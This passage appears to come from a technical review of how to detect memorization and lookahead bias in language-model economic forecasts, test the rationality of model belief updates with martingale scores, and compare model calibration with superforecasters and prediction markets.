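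L = P(up) + P(down)

On 28 July 2020 Eastman Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares traded up by roughly 318% the next day. When asked only about Kodak on 29 July, Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up". A backtest would give the model the headline "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients" and count the answer "good" as a successful forecast. (That headline gives away a good deal even to a reader with no memory of the event.)

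Kodak is an extreme case, but high recall was common. Across 91,357 headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023, recall averaged 0.41, and it was at least 0.95 for about 23% of them. In 7,806 queries about dates in 2024, after Llama's December 2023 training cutoff, recall never reached 0.0001.

A model can strongly favour one direction without having memorised the outcome, so Gao and colleagues also checked whether the recalled direction was right. They regressed the next day's return on P(up) − P(down) and found a slope of 0.264 percentage points (t = 3.53). The slope was 0.306 (t = 3.59) in the half of the sample with higher recall and −0.159 (t = −0.33) in the other half, where P(up) − P(down) hardly varies and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a slope as large as 0.306.

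A date can also suggest an answer to a model that has no memory of the event. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, asked models whether US economic growth exceeded 2% in a given quarter. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen strong quarter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen weak one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. A model trained only on text up to 2011 scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, presumably because growth above 2% was more common in some periods than in others. The baseline for a recall query should therefore be the score of a model that could not have known the outcomes, rather than chance. Six of seven modern open models still beat that baseline. Gao and colleagues' regressions subtract the average return of each company and each date, which should remove most of this kind of guessing.

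### The forecast-times-recall interaction

That a model remembers an outcome does not mean that it uses the memory when forecasting. To test for this, Gao and colleagues add recall, and the product of recall and the forecast, to a regression of outcomes on forecasts:

y = β₁f + β₂L + β₃(L × f) + residual

The interaction coefficient β₃ measures how much the slope of outcomes on forecasts increases with recall. If the model never uses its memory, γ is 0, the forecast equals m, and the slope is 1 at every level of recall, so β₃ is 0. If memory affects the forecast, the slope is 1 where recall is zero and higher where recall is positive, so β₃ is normally positive.

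It is not always positive, because the slope can fall as more of the surprise leaks in. With the variances in the example above, the slope peaks at about 2.08 when 24% of the surprise leaks in, then falls back to 1 when all of it does. A model that copied every outcome from memory would therefore pass a Mincer–Zarnowitz test perfectly. Gao and colleagues rule out complete leakage and assume that the slope does not fall over the range of recall in the data. That assumption is reasonable for their headline forecasts, which can only be −1 (bad for the share price), 0 (neutral) or +1 (good). Better memory makes such forecasts right more often but can't increase their spread much.

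A headline forecast one step more positive predicted a next-day return 0.209 percentage points higher. With the interaction between forecast and recall included, this slope was 0.141 at zero recall and 0.303 at full recall. If the slope at zero recall represents forecasting without memory, about a third of the model's apparent skill came from memory.

The other application used 106,994 earnings-call transcripts to predict companies' capital spending, as a percentage of their assets, two quarters later. Gao and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation increase in recall raised the slope by about 12%. But recall was close to zero for nearly all of these companies and quarters. The slope was 0.534 at zero recall and 0.547 overall, so by the same calculation memory accounted for only about 2% of the apparent skill.

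| Outcome and period | Slope on forecast alone (t) | Extra slope per standard deviation of recall | t-statistic of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns, 2012–2023 | 0.209 (12.18) | 0.067 | 3.64 |
| Returns, 2024 | 0.436 (6.47) | 0.058 | 1.06 |
| Capital spending, before cutoff | 0.547 (16.69) | 0.065 | 2.01 |
| Capital spending, after cutoff | 0.230 (3.44) | 0.091 | 1.35 |

Gao and colleagues stress that the interaction is no longer statistically significant after the training cutoff, as it should be if it came from memory. But measured per standard deviation of recall, the interaction hardly shrinks for returns and grows for capital spending. The estimates after the cutoff are less precise because the later samples are less than a tenth as large.

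The test assumes that recall is unrelated to how strongly news moves the outcome or how large the surprises are. That is doubtful for share prices. Llama's recall was highest for 2020, when prices were exceptionally volatile and good news could easily have moved a share further than usual. The slope would then be steeper at high recall even if the model used no memory. Kodak's price jump is probably also why the media covered the company so heavily, and therefore why Llama can recall it.

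If recall partly indicates which companies attract attention, the tiny differences in recall that remain after the cutoff may still do so, and the interaction would persist. The 2024 estimate for returns has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.16, which is consistent with either explanation. The capital spending results give another reason for caution, because P(up) − P(down) predicted spending even after the cutoff (t = 2.98), when the model could not have memorised the outcomes. That regression compares different companies within broad industries, so the tiny probabilities may reflect lasting differences between companies.

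The slope on the headline forecast also doubled in 2024, when memory could no longer help. A single year proves little, but overall the results support the claim that Llama has memorised many outcomes more strongly than the claim that its headline forecasts depend on them.

### Changing only the date

The test in *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) needs only the model's forecasts, whereas the interaction test needs outcomes and access to the model's probabilities. In one prompt, Eliseev and Seleznev tell the model that today is 15 May 2005, give it the current interest rate, growth and inflation, and ask for the interest rate a year ahead. They forbid it to use any knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except those figures. A second prompt has the same figures and prohibition but gives today's date as 15 February 2030. A model that obeyed would have the same information in both cases,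 so its forecasts should have the same distribution.

This is a paired design with the date as the cue. One forecast is for 2006 and the other for 2031, so the outcome does not cancel. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore have to assume that a forecaster whose knowledge ends in 2002 would respond to the same figures in the same way in 2005 and in 2030.

They tested Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 on the US interest rate, inflation and growth. For each of 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, they collected 100 forecasts with the real date and 100 with the fake one. All three models failed the test for all three variables. A model fails if the two distributions of forecasts differ clearly on even one date, but the differences were widespread, and largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. For example, given the figures for November 2008, the models predicted lower interest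 rates, inflation and growth when the prompt gave the real date, usually because they recognised the start of a recession.

In that example, the prohibition covered everything after November 2005. A model that drew on the 2008 financial stress broke the rule, but a human forecaster in November 2008 also knew about that stress. Eliseev and Seleznev read a sample of the explanations for two dates and found few references to anything after the forecast date. Failing this test is therefore good evidence that a model ignores its cutoff instruction, but weaker evidence that it uses the outcome.

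Their other test moves the prohibition forward to the real date, as in an ordinary backtest. A difference can then come from lookahead bias or from what they call context bias, which arises because a model knows far more about the circumstances of 2008 than it will about those of a date after its training. All three models failed again. At least one case plainly involved lookahead. Given a prompt dated August 2008 and asked to forecast inflation for July 2009, Qwen3 cited the fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

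A model might also fail because it is sensitive to the date itself. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev set the cutoff near the models' release and varied the forecast date up to 2035. The forecasts mostly changed much less than they had between real and fake dates. Qwen3's growth forecasts did depend on the month, but large differences remained when the months matched.

A model could pass the test and still have lookahead bias. For example, it might apply the cutoff slightly late in both prompts and so use the same post-cutoff information in each. The two distributions would then match even though both were contaminated.

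### Errors that the future predicts

*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) regressed a model's errors on later surprises, whereas the usual test regresses them on earlier information. The slope should be zero if the model uses no later information. The study asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, for the first published figure for US economic growth in each quarter, and told it not to use any information from after that quarter. The error e_t is the first published figure minus the model's estimate. The surprise ω_{t+1} is the next quarter's growth minus the Survey of Professional Forecasters' prediction for it.

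A simple regression of e_t on ω_{t+1} found no significant relationship. With controls for the survey forecast and for current and past growth, the coefficient was −0.268 for 1960–1989 and −0.164 for 1990–2024 without 2020, both significant at the 1% level. In the later period, the model's figure for the current quarter was 0.16 points higher when growth in the next quarter beat expectations by one point, holding actual growth fixed. The model seems to have blended neighbouring quarters. But over the whole period with 2020 included, the coefficient was only −0.015 and not significant. Crane and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

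The test relies on the professionals' forecasts being rational. If they underreact to good news, growth in the next quarter will tend to beat their forecasts. A model that used the same news more fully might also overestimate the current quarter, which would produce a negative coefficient without any knowledge of the future. Crane and colleagues consider this unlikely, because a model with better insight than the professionals should be able to avoid such predictable errors. A second problem is that the survey takes place in the middle of a quarter, so the "surprise" can include news from the quarter's last weeks, which the model was allowed to use.

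### Whether backtests can measure skill

These tests are meant to detect contamination. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that researchers can't also subtract it, for example by treating the slope at zero recall as the model's true skill. Researchers want to know how the model would have answered if its training had stopped before the outcome. Once the model has been trained on the outcome, a correct forecast could come from skill or from memory, and a wrong one could be a real attempt or an imitation of what a forecaster of the time would have said. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu prove that, without further assumptions, the model's outputs are compatible with every possible answer to the researchers' question.

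They also point out that any test of memory gives only a lower bound on what the model remembers. A model that answers "unknown" when given just a company and a date might still recall the outcome when given the headline. If so, the slope of 0.141 at zero recall still partly reflects memory.

Telling a model to forget what it knows does not solve the problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in each quarter exceeded 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for those afterwards. After its real cutoff in October 2023, it was right for two of the five quarters in their data (40%). They warn that samples this small cannot reliably distinguish skill from memory. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested the same kind of instruction on nine models, using 470 questions from the forecasting site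 Metaculus. Arunkumar and colleagues summarise its result as a 52% gap between pretended and true ignorance.

The objection is correct for a researcher who has only the fully trained model. But it is possible to train a model that stops earlier. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares versions of a model trained on text up to different years. Let f₀ be the forecast from a version that could not have known the outcome, and f₁ the forecast from the latest version, both for the same headline. The regression for the next day's return r is

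r = β₁f₀ + β₂(f₁ − f₀) + company and date effects + residual

This is close to a paired design, with the later training text as the cue. If β₂ is positive, the part of the forecast that the later version added predicts returns. For PIT-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters, β₂ was 0.401 percentage points (t = 10.98). According to the paper, this is unlikely to be simply because the later version is a better model, since the performance of the versions without lookahead was stable after 2014. The main limitation is that these models are far smaller than the ones people actually use.

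### Backtested and real-time inflation forecasts

Researchers using a large commercial model can instead collect forecasts in real time, before the outcomes are known. In *ChatMacro*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo for US inflation forecasts every hour from May 2024 to June 2025. They later used almost the same prompt to generate backtests for January 2019 to April 2024, and compared the model's estimates of the current month's inflation with those of the Cleveland Fed.

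| Period | GPT-4 Turbo: mean squared error | Cleveland Fed: mean squared error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest, January 2019 to April 2023 | 0.217 | 0.098 | 2.2 |
| Backtest, May 2023 to April 2024 | 0.230 | 0.018 | 12.8 |
| Real time, May 2024 to June 2025 | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.3 |

Alam and colleagues take April 2023 as the model's training cutoff, although OpenAI has also given December 2023. The model got the direction of change wrong in 24% of months before April 2023 and in 54% of months in real time. Its error was smallest in absolute terms in real time, but inflation was also much steadier then, so they prefer the ratio.

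The backtests also showed something close to a direct leak. In those dated May 2021, 17.5% of the model's inflation forecasts for May 2022 were exactly 8.6%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the actual figure was 8.53%.

The worse performance after the cutoff is harder to interpret because GPT-4 Turbo, which had no internet access, lacked both its memory of the outcomes and the recent prices and news that any forecaster would use. The Cleveland Fed's estimates continued to include the latest data. GPT-4 Turbo's real-time forecasts for the coming year barely changed from month to month, as one would expect from a forecaster without news. When Alam and colleagues added search results to the prompt, the forecasts changed more but did not necessarily become more accurate.

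Newer models with web search do much better. In the six-month live test reported in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, GPT-5 tied with the consensus of professional economists on a score that combined sixteen US indicators, weighted by their effect on share prices. It could not have memorised those outcomes, because nobody had published them yet. GPT-4 Turbo's poor real-time results therefore reflect the limits of an old model without current news more than those of language models in general. They also do not show how much of its earlier accuracy came from memory.

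Comparing accuracy can also miss memory that a recall query would detect. When Arunkumar and colleagues used language models to estimate US growth from central bank statements, the models that might have known the outcomes had errors at most a few percent smaller than those of a model that could not have known them. With 50 quarters of data, the smallest difference their test could reliably detect was 8.8% to 13.1%.

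## Belief updates that can be predicted in advance

A model may have memorized past outcomes, and future ones can take months to arrive. An analyst can avoid relying on either by studying how the model revises its probabilities. Nordhaus tested whether one revision of an economic forecast predicts the next. The same idea works for any probability that a model gives both before and after it reads or reasons further, even on questions that will never be resolved.

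### Why rational updates have no expected direction

Write b₀ for a forecaster's first probability, based on information I₀, and b₁ for a later one, based on information I₁ that includes I₀ and more. If the forecaster is rational, both are conditional expectations of the same outcome y. By the law of iterated expectations, averaging the better-informed forecast over everything the forecaster might learn gives back the earlier one:

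E[b₁ | I₀] = E[E(y | I₁) | I₀] = E[y | I₀] = b₀

The martingale property means that the change in belief, Δb = b₁ − b₀, averages zero given the initial information I₀, so E[Δb · W] = 0 for any variable W known at the start. If a regression of Δb on such a variable gives a nonzero slope, the forecaster fails the rationality test. The analyst can run this test without knowing the outcome.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives the example of someone watching two tosses of a fair coin. The probability of two heads starts at 25%, and the first toss changes it to 50% or 0%. The observer knows in advance that the probability will move by 25 points, but not in which direction.

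The test has two limitations. A forecaster who always answers 50% passes because they never update. A forecaster who interprets new evidence perfectly can still fail if their starting beliefs are wrong. For example, if events they rate at 90% happen only 70% of the time, good evidence will tend to lower those ratings, and the analyst could mistake this correction for a fault in the updating.

### The martingale score

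He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the test to language models with the regression

Δb = β₀ + β₁b₀ + u

They call the slope β₁ the martingale score. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, a pattern they call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.05, a belief of 80% gains three points more on average than a belief of 20%. The score ignores the intercept, so a model that raised every belief by five points would score zero despite violating the martingale property.

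They tested six models, all now old: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and the Maverick and Scout versions of Llama 4. The questions came from three domains: event forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. Models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves. The models had no system prompt, one telling them to doubt their opinions, or one telling them to argue only for what they already believed.

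GPT-4o acted as a judge, reading the models' reasoning and assigning a probability after each step, so each score describes the change over one step. The models did not state their own probabilities.

| Domain | Chain of thought: positive slopes | Mean slope | Debate: positive slopes | Mean slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event forecasts | 18 of 18 | 0.037 | 6 of 18 | −0.010 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 18 of 18 | 0.102 | 17 of 18 | 0.072 |
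| Paper reviews | 15 of 18 | 0.057 | 18 of 18 | 0.143 |

Of the 54 chain-of-thought slopes, 51 were positive, and 48 of those were significant at the 5% level. The means in the table are simple averages of the published slopes. He and colleagues report chain-of-thought averages of 0.037 for forecasts, 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper reviews, but 0.086 matches the mean of only the 15 positive paper-review slopes. All three negative slopes came from paper reviews in which the prompt told the model to argue only for its existing belief. That prompt should have produced the most entrenchment, so the score may not measure entrenchment well for paper reviews.

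The debate results are weaker and more mixed. He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, and none of its slopes in forecasting differed significantly from zero. For paper reviews, however, the average slope was higher with debate than with chain of thought.

A positive score doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning made the beliefs worse. The outcome cancels out of the change in belief, as it does in a paired design:

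Δb = (y − b₀) − (y − b₁)

The score is therefore the slope of the first error on b₀ minus the slope of the final error on b₀. It can be positive because the final beliefs are too extreme or because the first ones were not extreme enough. Suppose a model starts at 40% and 60% for events with true probabilities of 30% and 70%, then reaches the correct probabilities by reasoning. Its score is 1, which is a large violation, even though every update made its beliefs more accurate.

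Finding out which explanation applies requires outcomes. He and colleagues found that setups with martingale scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. For chain-of-thought forecasts, a martingale score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. A martingale score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25. The relationship remained when they controlled for differences such as model and prompt, but they say they did not demonstrate it for paper reviews. They also observed a small tendency for reasoning to move beliefs towards the truth. The slopes are good evidence that the updates were predictable, but weaker evidence that the reasoning made beliefs less accurate.

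### What a noisy judge does to the score

The judge's readings contain errors, and an error in b₀ also enters Δb with the opposite sign. This pushes the slope down, as in the regressions of errors on revisions that Afrouzi and colleagues examined.

Let β be the true slope and r the reliability of the readings, meaning the share of their variance that comes from real differences in belief. If the errors have variance σ² and are independent of the beliefs and of one another, the covariance between the measured change and the measured starting belief is β Var(b₀) − σ², and the variance of the measured starting belief is Var(b₀) + σ². Dividing the first by the second gives the slope that the regression tends to:

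βr − (1 − r)

At a reliability of 0.94, a rational model scores about −0.06, so independent noise can't explain the positive scores. Correcting for the noise would make them larger. For example, a measured slope of 0.037 would imply a true slope of about 0.10.

He and colleagues' checks on their judge suggest, though, that it tended to make the same error at every step of a transcript. Its readings correlated at 0.72 to 0.88 with those of two human evaluators and three other models. The correlation with DeepSeek V3, which read by far the most transcripts, was 0.78. If the judge's reliability were 0.78 and all its errors were independent, a measured slope of 0.037 would imply a true slope of 0.33 per step. Differences between beliefs would then grow about seventeenfold in ten steps, which is hardly possible for numbers between 0 and 1.

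A constant error cancels out of the change in belief. If neighbouring errors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the slope tends to βr − (1 − ρ)(1 − r). When ρ is 1, this is βr, so a rational model scores zero and an entrenched one scores slightly too low. Constant errors can't explain the positive scores either.

Growing errors in the judge's assessments could explain these scores. GPT-4o, the judge, was told to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", so the numbers are its own beliefs after reading the argument. If reading each new step pushed its assessments 4% further from 50%, even a rational model would score 0.04.

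The judge also received all the steps at once, so its early readings may reflect later steps. Suppose beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points across questions and change by 11 points in a typical step. If each reading already includes a quarter of the next change, a rational model scores about 0.036, nearly the average for forecasts. Nobody has measured the actual fraction. Agreement between judges can't show whether early readings reflect later steps, because the human evaluators did the task in the same way. It would be better to show a judge only the steps up to the one it is rating, in a fresh session each time.

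### Correcting the slope with an earlier belief

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, corrected the score for noise and found the opposite of entrenchment. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 to search for the best result in published datasets, for example the combination of ligand, solvent and temperature that gives a reaction its highest yield. Over ten rounds, each model proposed a few experiments at a time and received the results before proposing more. GPT-5-mini read the reasoning from each round separately, so that later rounds could not influence its readings, and estimated the probability that each option, such as a particular ligand, belonged to the best combination.

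Their correction uses the belief from one round earlier as an instrument, a variable that is related to the true belief but not to the error in measuring it. With b_t for the belief in round t, the corrected slope is

Cov(b_{t+1} − b_t, b_{t−1}) / Cov(b_t, b_{t−1})

The error in the reading of b_{t−1} does not appear in b_t or b_{t+1}, so the noise drops out of both covariances. Akke and colleagues checked this by taking noisy measurements of the beliefs of a simulated agent that updated perfectly. The ordinary slope was −0.035, wrongly indicating overreaction, while the corrected slope was 0.002, with a confidence interval that included zero.

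The correction assumes that errors in different rounds are unrelated. If the judge's errors correlate at 0.5 between neighbouring rounds and 0.25 between rounds two apart, the correction leaves half of the spurious covariance, so a rational agent still appears to overreact.

After the correction, the slopes were still negative with all three kinds of prompt, which gave the full chemistry, replaced chemical names with generic labels, or disguised the whole problem as a choice among things like cars and trees. The result was the same when beliefs were inferred without a judge, from the experiments the models chose.

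Part of the apparent overreaction could come from overconfident starting beliefs. On one reaction, GPT-5.4 chose the popular ligand X-Phos 63% of the time when it saw the real names and 12% of the time when the problem was disguised. A strong belief in a famous ligand should fall when the results disappoint. The judged beliefs were clearly overconfident, and Akke and colleagues could not tell whether the overconfidence came from the models or the judge. But the slopes were also negative in the disguised version, where the models had no chemistry to be overconfident about, so overreaction to the data probably explains some of the effect.

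The two studies' results differ in sign but may be compatible. In the chain-of-thought experiments by He and colleagues, models mostly reasoned about information they already had, whereas Akke and colleagues gave them new data every round. A model could become more confident in its existing opinion when reasoning without new data and still give new data too much weight when it receives some.

The strength of the evidence may matter too. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

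Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, report underreaction in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Across 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and dated news, the models' forecasts often moved in the same direction as those of the site's human forecasters, but not as far. Because the benchmark was the change in the human forecast, the result shows irrationality only if the human crowd reacted correctly to the news. When the models stated their confidence in words, they used a scale from 1 to 10, which is usually too coarse to show a justified change of three percentage points.

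### Excess movement

Augenblick and Rabin's test compares how much a forecaster's beliefs move with how much the forecaster's uncertainty falls. When a probability changes from b₀ to b₁, the movement is (b₁ − b₀)². The uncertainty at probability b is b(1 − b), which is largest at 50%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

In the coin example, the observer starts with an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the belief falls from 25% to 0% and stays there, a movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, the belief goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.3125. The average of the two is 0.1875.

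The general result follows from the martingale property, because for any single update

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2b₀ − 1)(b₀ − b₁)

The first bracket is known at the start and the second averages zero, so the product also averages zero. A positive average means beliefs tend to drift back towards 50%. The test can't detect bad updates from exactly 50%, because the first bracket is zero there.

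Augenblick and Rabin tested the forecasts of more than three thousand people on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Akke and colleagues found excess movement in models' beliefs in every round, again after correcting for noise. Those beliefs moved about three times as much in the first update as in later ones.

Noise inflates this statistic by twice its variance per update, so noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points adds 0.005 each time. Augenblick and Rabin ask whether an analyst should always remove it, because random fluctuation in people's actual beliefs is itself a departure from rationality. The same question arises when a language model gives 60% in one conversation and 70% in another. Users receive the model's own random variation, whereas the judge's misreadings of a transcript have nothing to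 do with the model. An analyst can separate the two by having the judge reread one transcript several times and the model answer the same prompt several times.

### Ceilings and evidence chosen with hindsight

Researchers also measure updating by giving a model more and more evidence and checking how quickly its forecasts approach the truth. Calculating this rate, called the update slope, requires known outcomes, while calculating the martingale score does not. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, show that the update slope can be misleading in two ways.

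Jenkins and Cardei gave seven models four levels of evidence, from none to a full briefing, and regressed the probability of the actual outcome on the level. If this probability starts at a₀ and never falls as evidence is added, the steepest possible path stays at a₀ for the first two levels and then jumps to 1, which gives a slope of 0.4(1 − a₀). The maximum slope is therefore 0.20 for a model that starts at 0.5 and 0.04 for one that starts at 0.9. Ranking models by raw slope penalises those with good starting forecasts, so Jenkins and Cardei suggest also reporting each slope as a share of its maximum.

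The martingale score also has a ceiling. If a model's starting beliefs are 5% and 95%, they can spread only to 0% and 100%, so the score can't exceed about 0.11. Starting beliefs of 40% and 60% allow a score of up to 4. Comparisons between domains should therefore account for how extreme the starting beliefs were.

They also found that forecasts moved more when the model preparing the evidence had access to the outcome. For 40 resolved questions from the prediction site Manifold, a language model wrote one set of briefings with access to the outcome, under instructions not to reveal it, and another set without access. Forecasts started at about 0.52 in both cases. With the full briefing, they reached 0.687 when the writer had access to the outcome and 0.566 when it did not. The update slope, measured as a share of the ceiling, was about four times as large with access. A search for explicit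 leaks had flagged only 1.67% of the material.

The writer may have favoured facts that pointed towards the outcome, or the briefings written without hindsight may have contained weaker evidence. Jenkins and Cardei can't fully separate these explanations. Either way, they recommend that whoever prepares the evidence should not know the outcome.

The martingale score may not reveal such hindsight. Suppose the starting forecasts are well calibrated and the evidence moves each one a fifth of the way towards the outcome. Seven in ten of the events rated at 70% happen, and their forecasts rise by 6 points. The forecasts for the other three fall by 14. The average change is zero, so the forecasts pass both the martingale score and the test for excess movement. A model that recalls outcomes while reasoning could pass for the same reason.

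Jenkins and Cardei also measured noise in a simple way, by asking for each forecast three times. Random variation made up 4.1% of the variance in starting forecasts. Correcting for it changed the slope of the total change on the starting forecast from −0.582 to −0.564, as the formula for a noisy judge implies with r = 0.959. However, repeating the question measures only the model's random variation, not errors that a judge makes every time.

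### Adding a cue to the regression

He and colleagues let the intercept and slope of their regression vary with the model, domain, reasoning technique and prompt. A cue could enter in the same way. None of these studies tested for hidden conditioning like this, so the following is a proposal rather than an established method:

Δb = β₀ + β₁(b₀ − ½) + β₂c + β₃c(b₀ − ½) + u

As in the error regression, c marks whether the cue is present. The cue here is a well-known researcher's name, added to the prompt by coin toss. For a rational model, all four coefficients are zero. If β₂ is 0.03, a belief that starts at 50% drifts three points further upwards when the name is present. If β₃ is 0.05, the name makes the model more entrenched. Independent noise of the same size in both groups lowers their slopes equally, so it can't create a difference between them, but it does shrink any real difference.

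The timing of the cue determines what the regression can detect. If the name is present from the start and raises every forecast by five points, b₀ and b₁ rise together and the change between them is unaffected, so detecting the effect requires a paired design. If the name first appears between the two forecasts, the update includes its whole effect. This version would also work for an opinion that the user states midway through a conversation.

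Asking a question twice can itself change the answer, so the group without the cue needs the same follow-up question. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling, even though it received no new information.

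A cue that changes how strongly a model reacts to news, like the earlier sentence about being a rational investor, can leave β₂ at zero when good and bad news are equally common. The analyst can detect this by giving both groups the same news and comparing the sizes of their updates separately for good and bad news. If a judge reads the beliefs, the analyst should first remove the name from the transcripts, or the judge's own reaction to the name will look like the model's.

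## Calibration studies of event forecasts

Most studies of how well language models forecast real events compare the forecasts with outcomes, which the martingale test does not require. Many of these studies measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Calibration matters to anyone who acts on a forecast, but a calibrated model can still give two users different answers to the same question.

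### Reliability curves and Murphy's split

To draw a reliability curve, an analyst sorts forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots how often the events in each bin happened against the average forecast in that bin. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

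Suppose a model assigns a probability of 30% to each of 50 events, of which 10 happen, and 70% to each of another 50, of which 30 happen. The observed frequencies are 20% and 60%, so both groups of forecasts are 10 points too high and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10.

Chance alone produces some calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster rates 100 independent events at 50%, the number that happen will differ from 50 by about four on average, a gap of about 0.04 between the forecast and the observed frequency in that bin. Small differences in ECE are therefore weak evidence of a real difference in calibration unless the sample is large.

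In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the frequencies in the bins differ from the overall frequency, and uncertainty depends only on how many of the events happen. In the example, 40% of all events happen, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Reliability is 0.10² = 0.01, resolution is 0.20² = 0.04, and the Brier score is 0.21. (The split is exact only if all the forecasts in a bin are the same.)

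A cue can lower resolution without affecting reliability. The first section's five-point email-address distortion adds 0.0025 to the Brier score. If the true probabilities are spread evenly over a wide range, nearly all of that increase appears in Murphy's decomposition as lost resolution, just as it would if the forecasts were based on slightly less information about the events.

Early calibration studies of language models used questions with known answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that Anthropic's larger models of the time were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Calibration got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Those models are long obsolete, and answering factual questions differs from forecasting events, but the result was an early sign that calibration depends on how the question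 is presented.

### Forecasting in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, still had a modest lead on the benchmark ForecastBench. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters.

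Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters forecast only once, in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges the problem and has planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Metaculus's live tournaments avoid this objection because people and bots answer the same questions at nearly the same time. The head-to-head score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that two teams gave to the actual outcome. Metaculus reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question in spring 2026, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap of 0.26 points (p = 0.935).

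These comparisons measure accuracy. The most detailed calibration results come from Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses questions from the prediction market Kalshi. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark and scored 23 models and model variants on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. About three-quarters of the events were in sports. All the models received the same news summaries and market prices.

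| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| o3 | 0.188 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 0.165 |

Newer models have replaced all of these, but the table shows how far calibration and accuracy can diverge. Llama 4 Scout had a lower calibration error than the market price but was much less accurate.

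In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (September 2026) gave six models far less information, sending them 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket without news or prices. On the later half of the questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always giving the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216, which is Murphy's uncertainty term. The difference, 0.024 to 0.033, is resolution minus reliability and measures how much the models improved on that frequency. The five-point distortion from the first section would cancel roughly a tenth of this improvement.

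Li and colleagues say these later questions fall after the training cutoffs of all four Claude models, but they list three of the cutoffs as later than 30 June 2025, the boundary they used. Those three models may therefore have memorised some outcomes. Memory probably didn't help much, because Claude Opus 4.1, the only model with a cutoff before that date, had the best score.

### What a fixed prompt can reveal

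None of these studies was designed to detect hidden conditioning, and most could not have detected it. Li and colleagues gave every model only the question. Metaculus gave its 65 in-house bots the same prompt, which tells each model that it is "a professional forecaster interviewing for a job" and that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. A fixed prompt makes the comparison between models fair. But because every bot received the job-interview framing, these results can't show how much it changed the forecasts, if at all.

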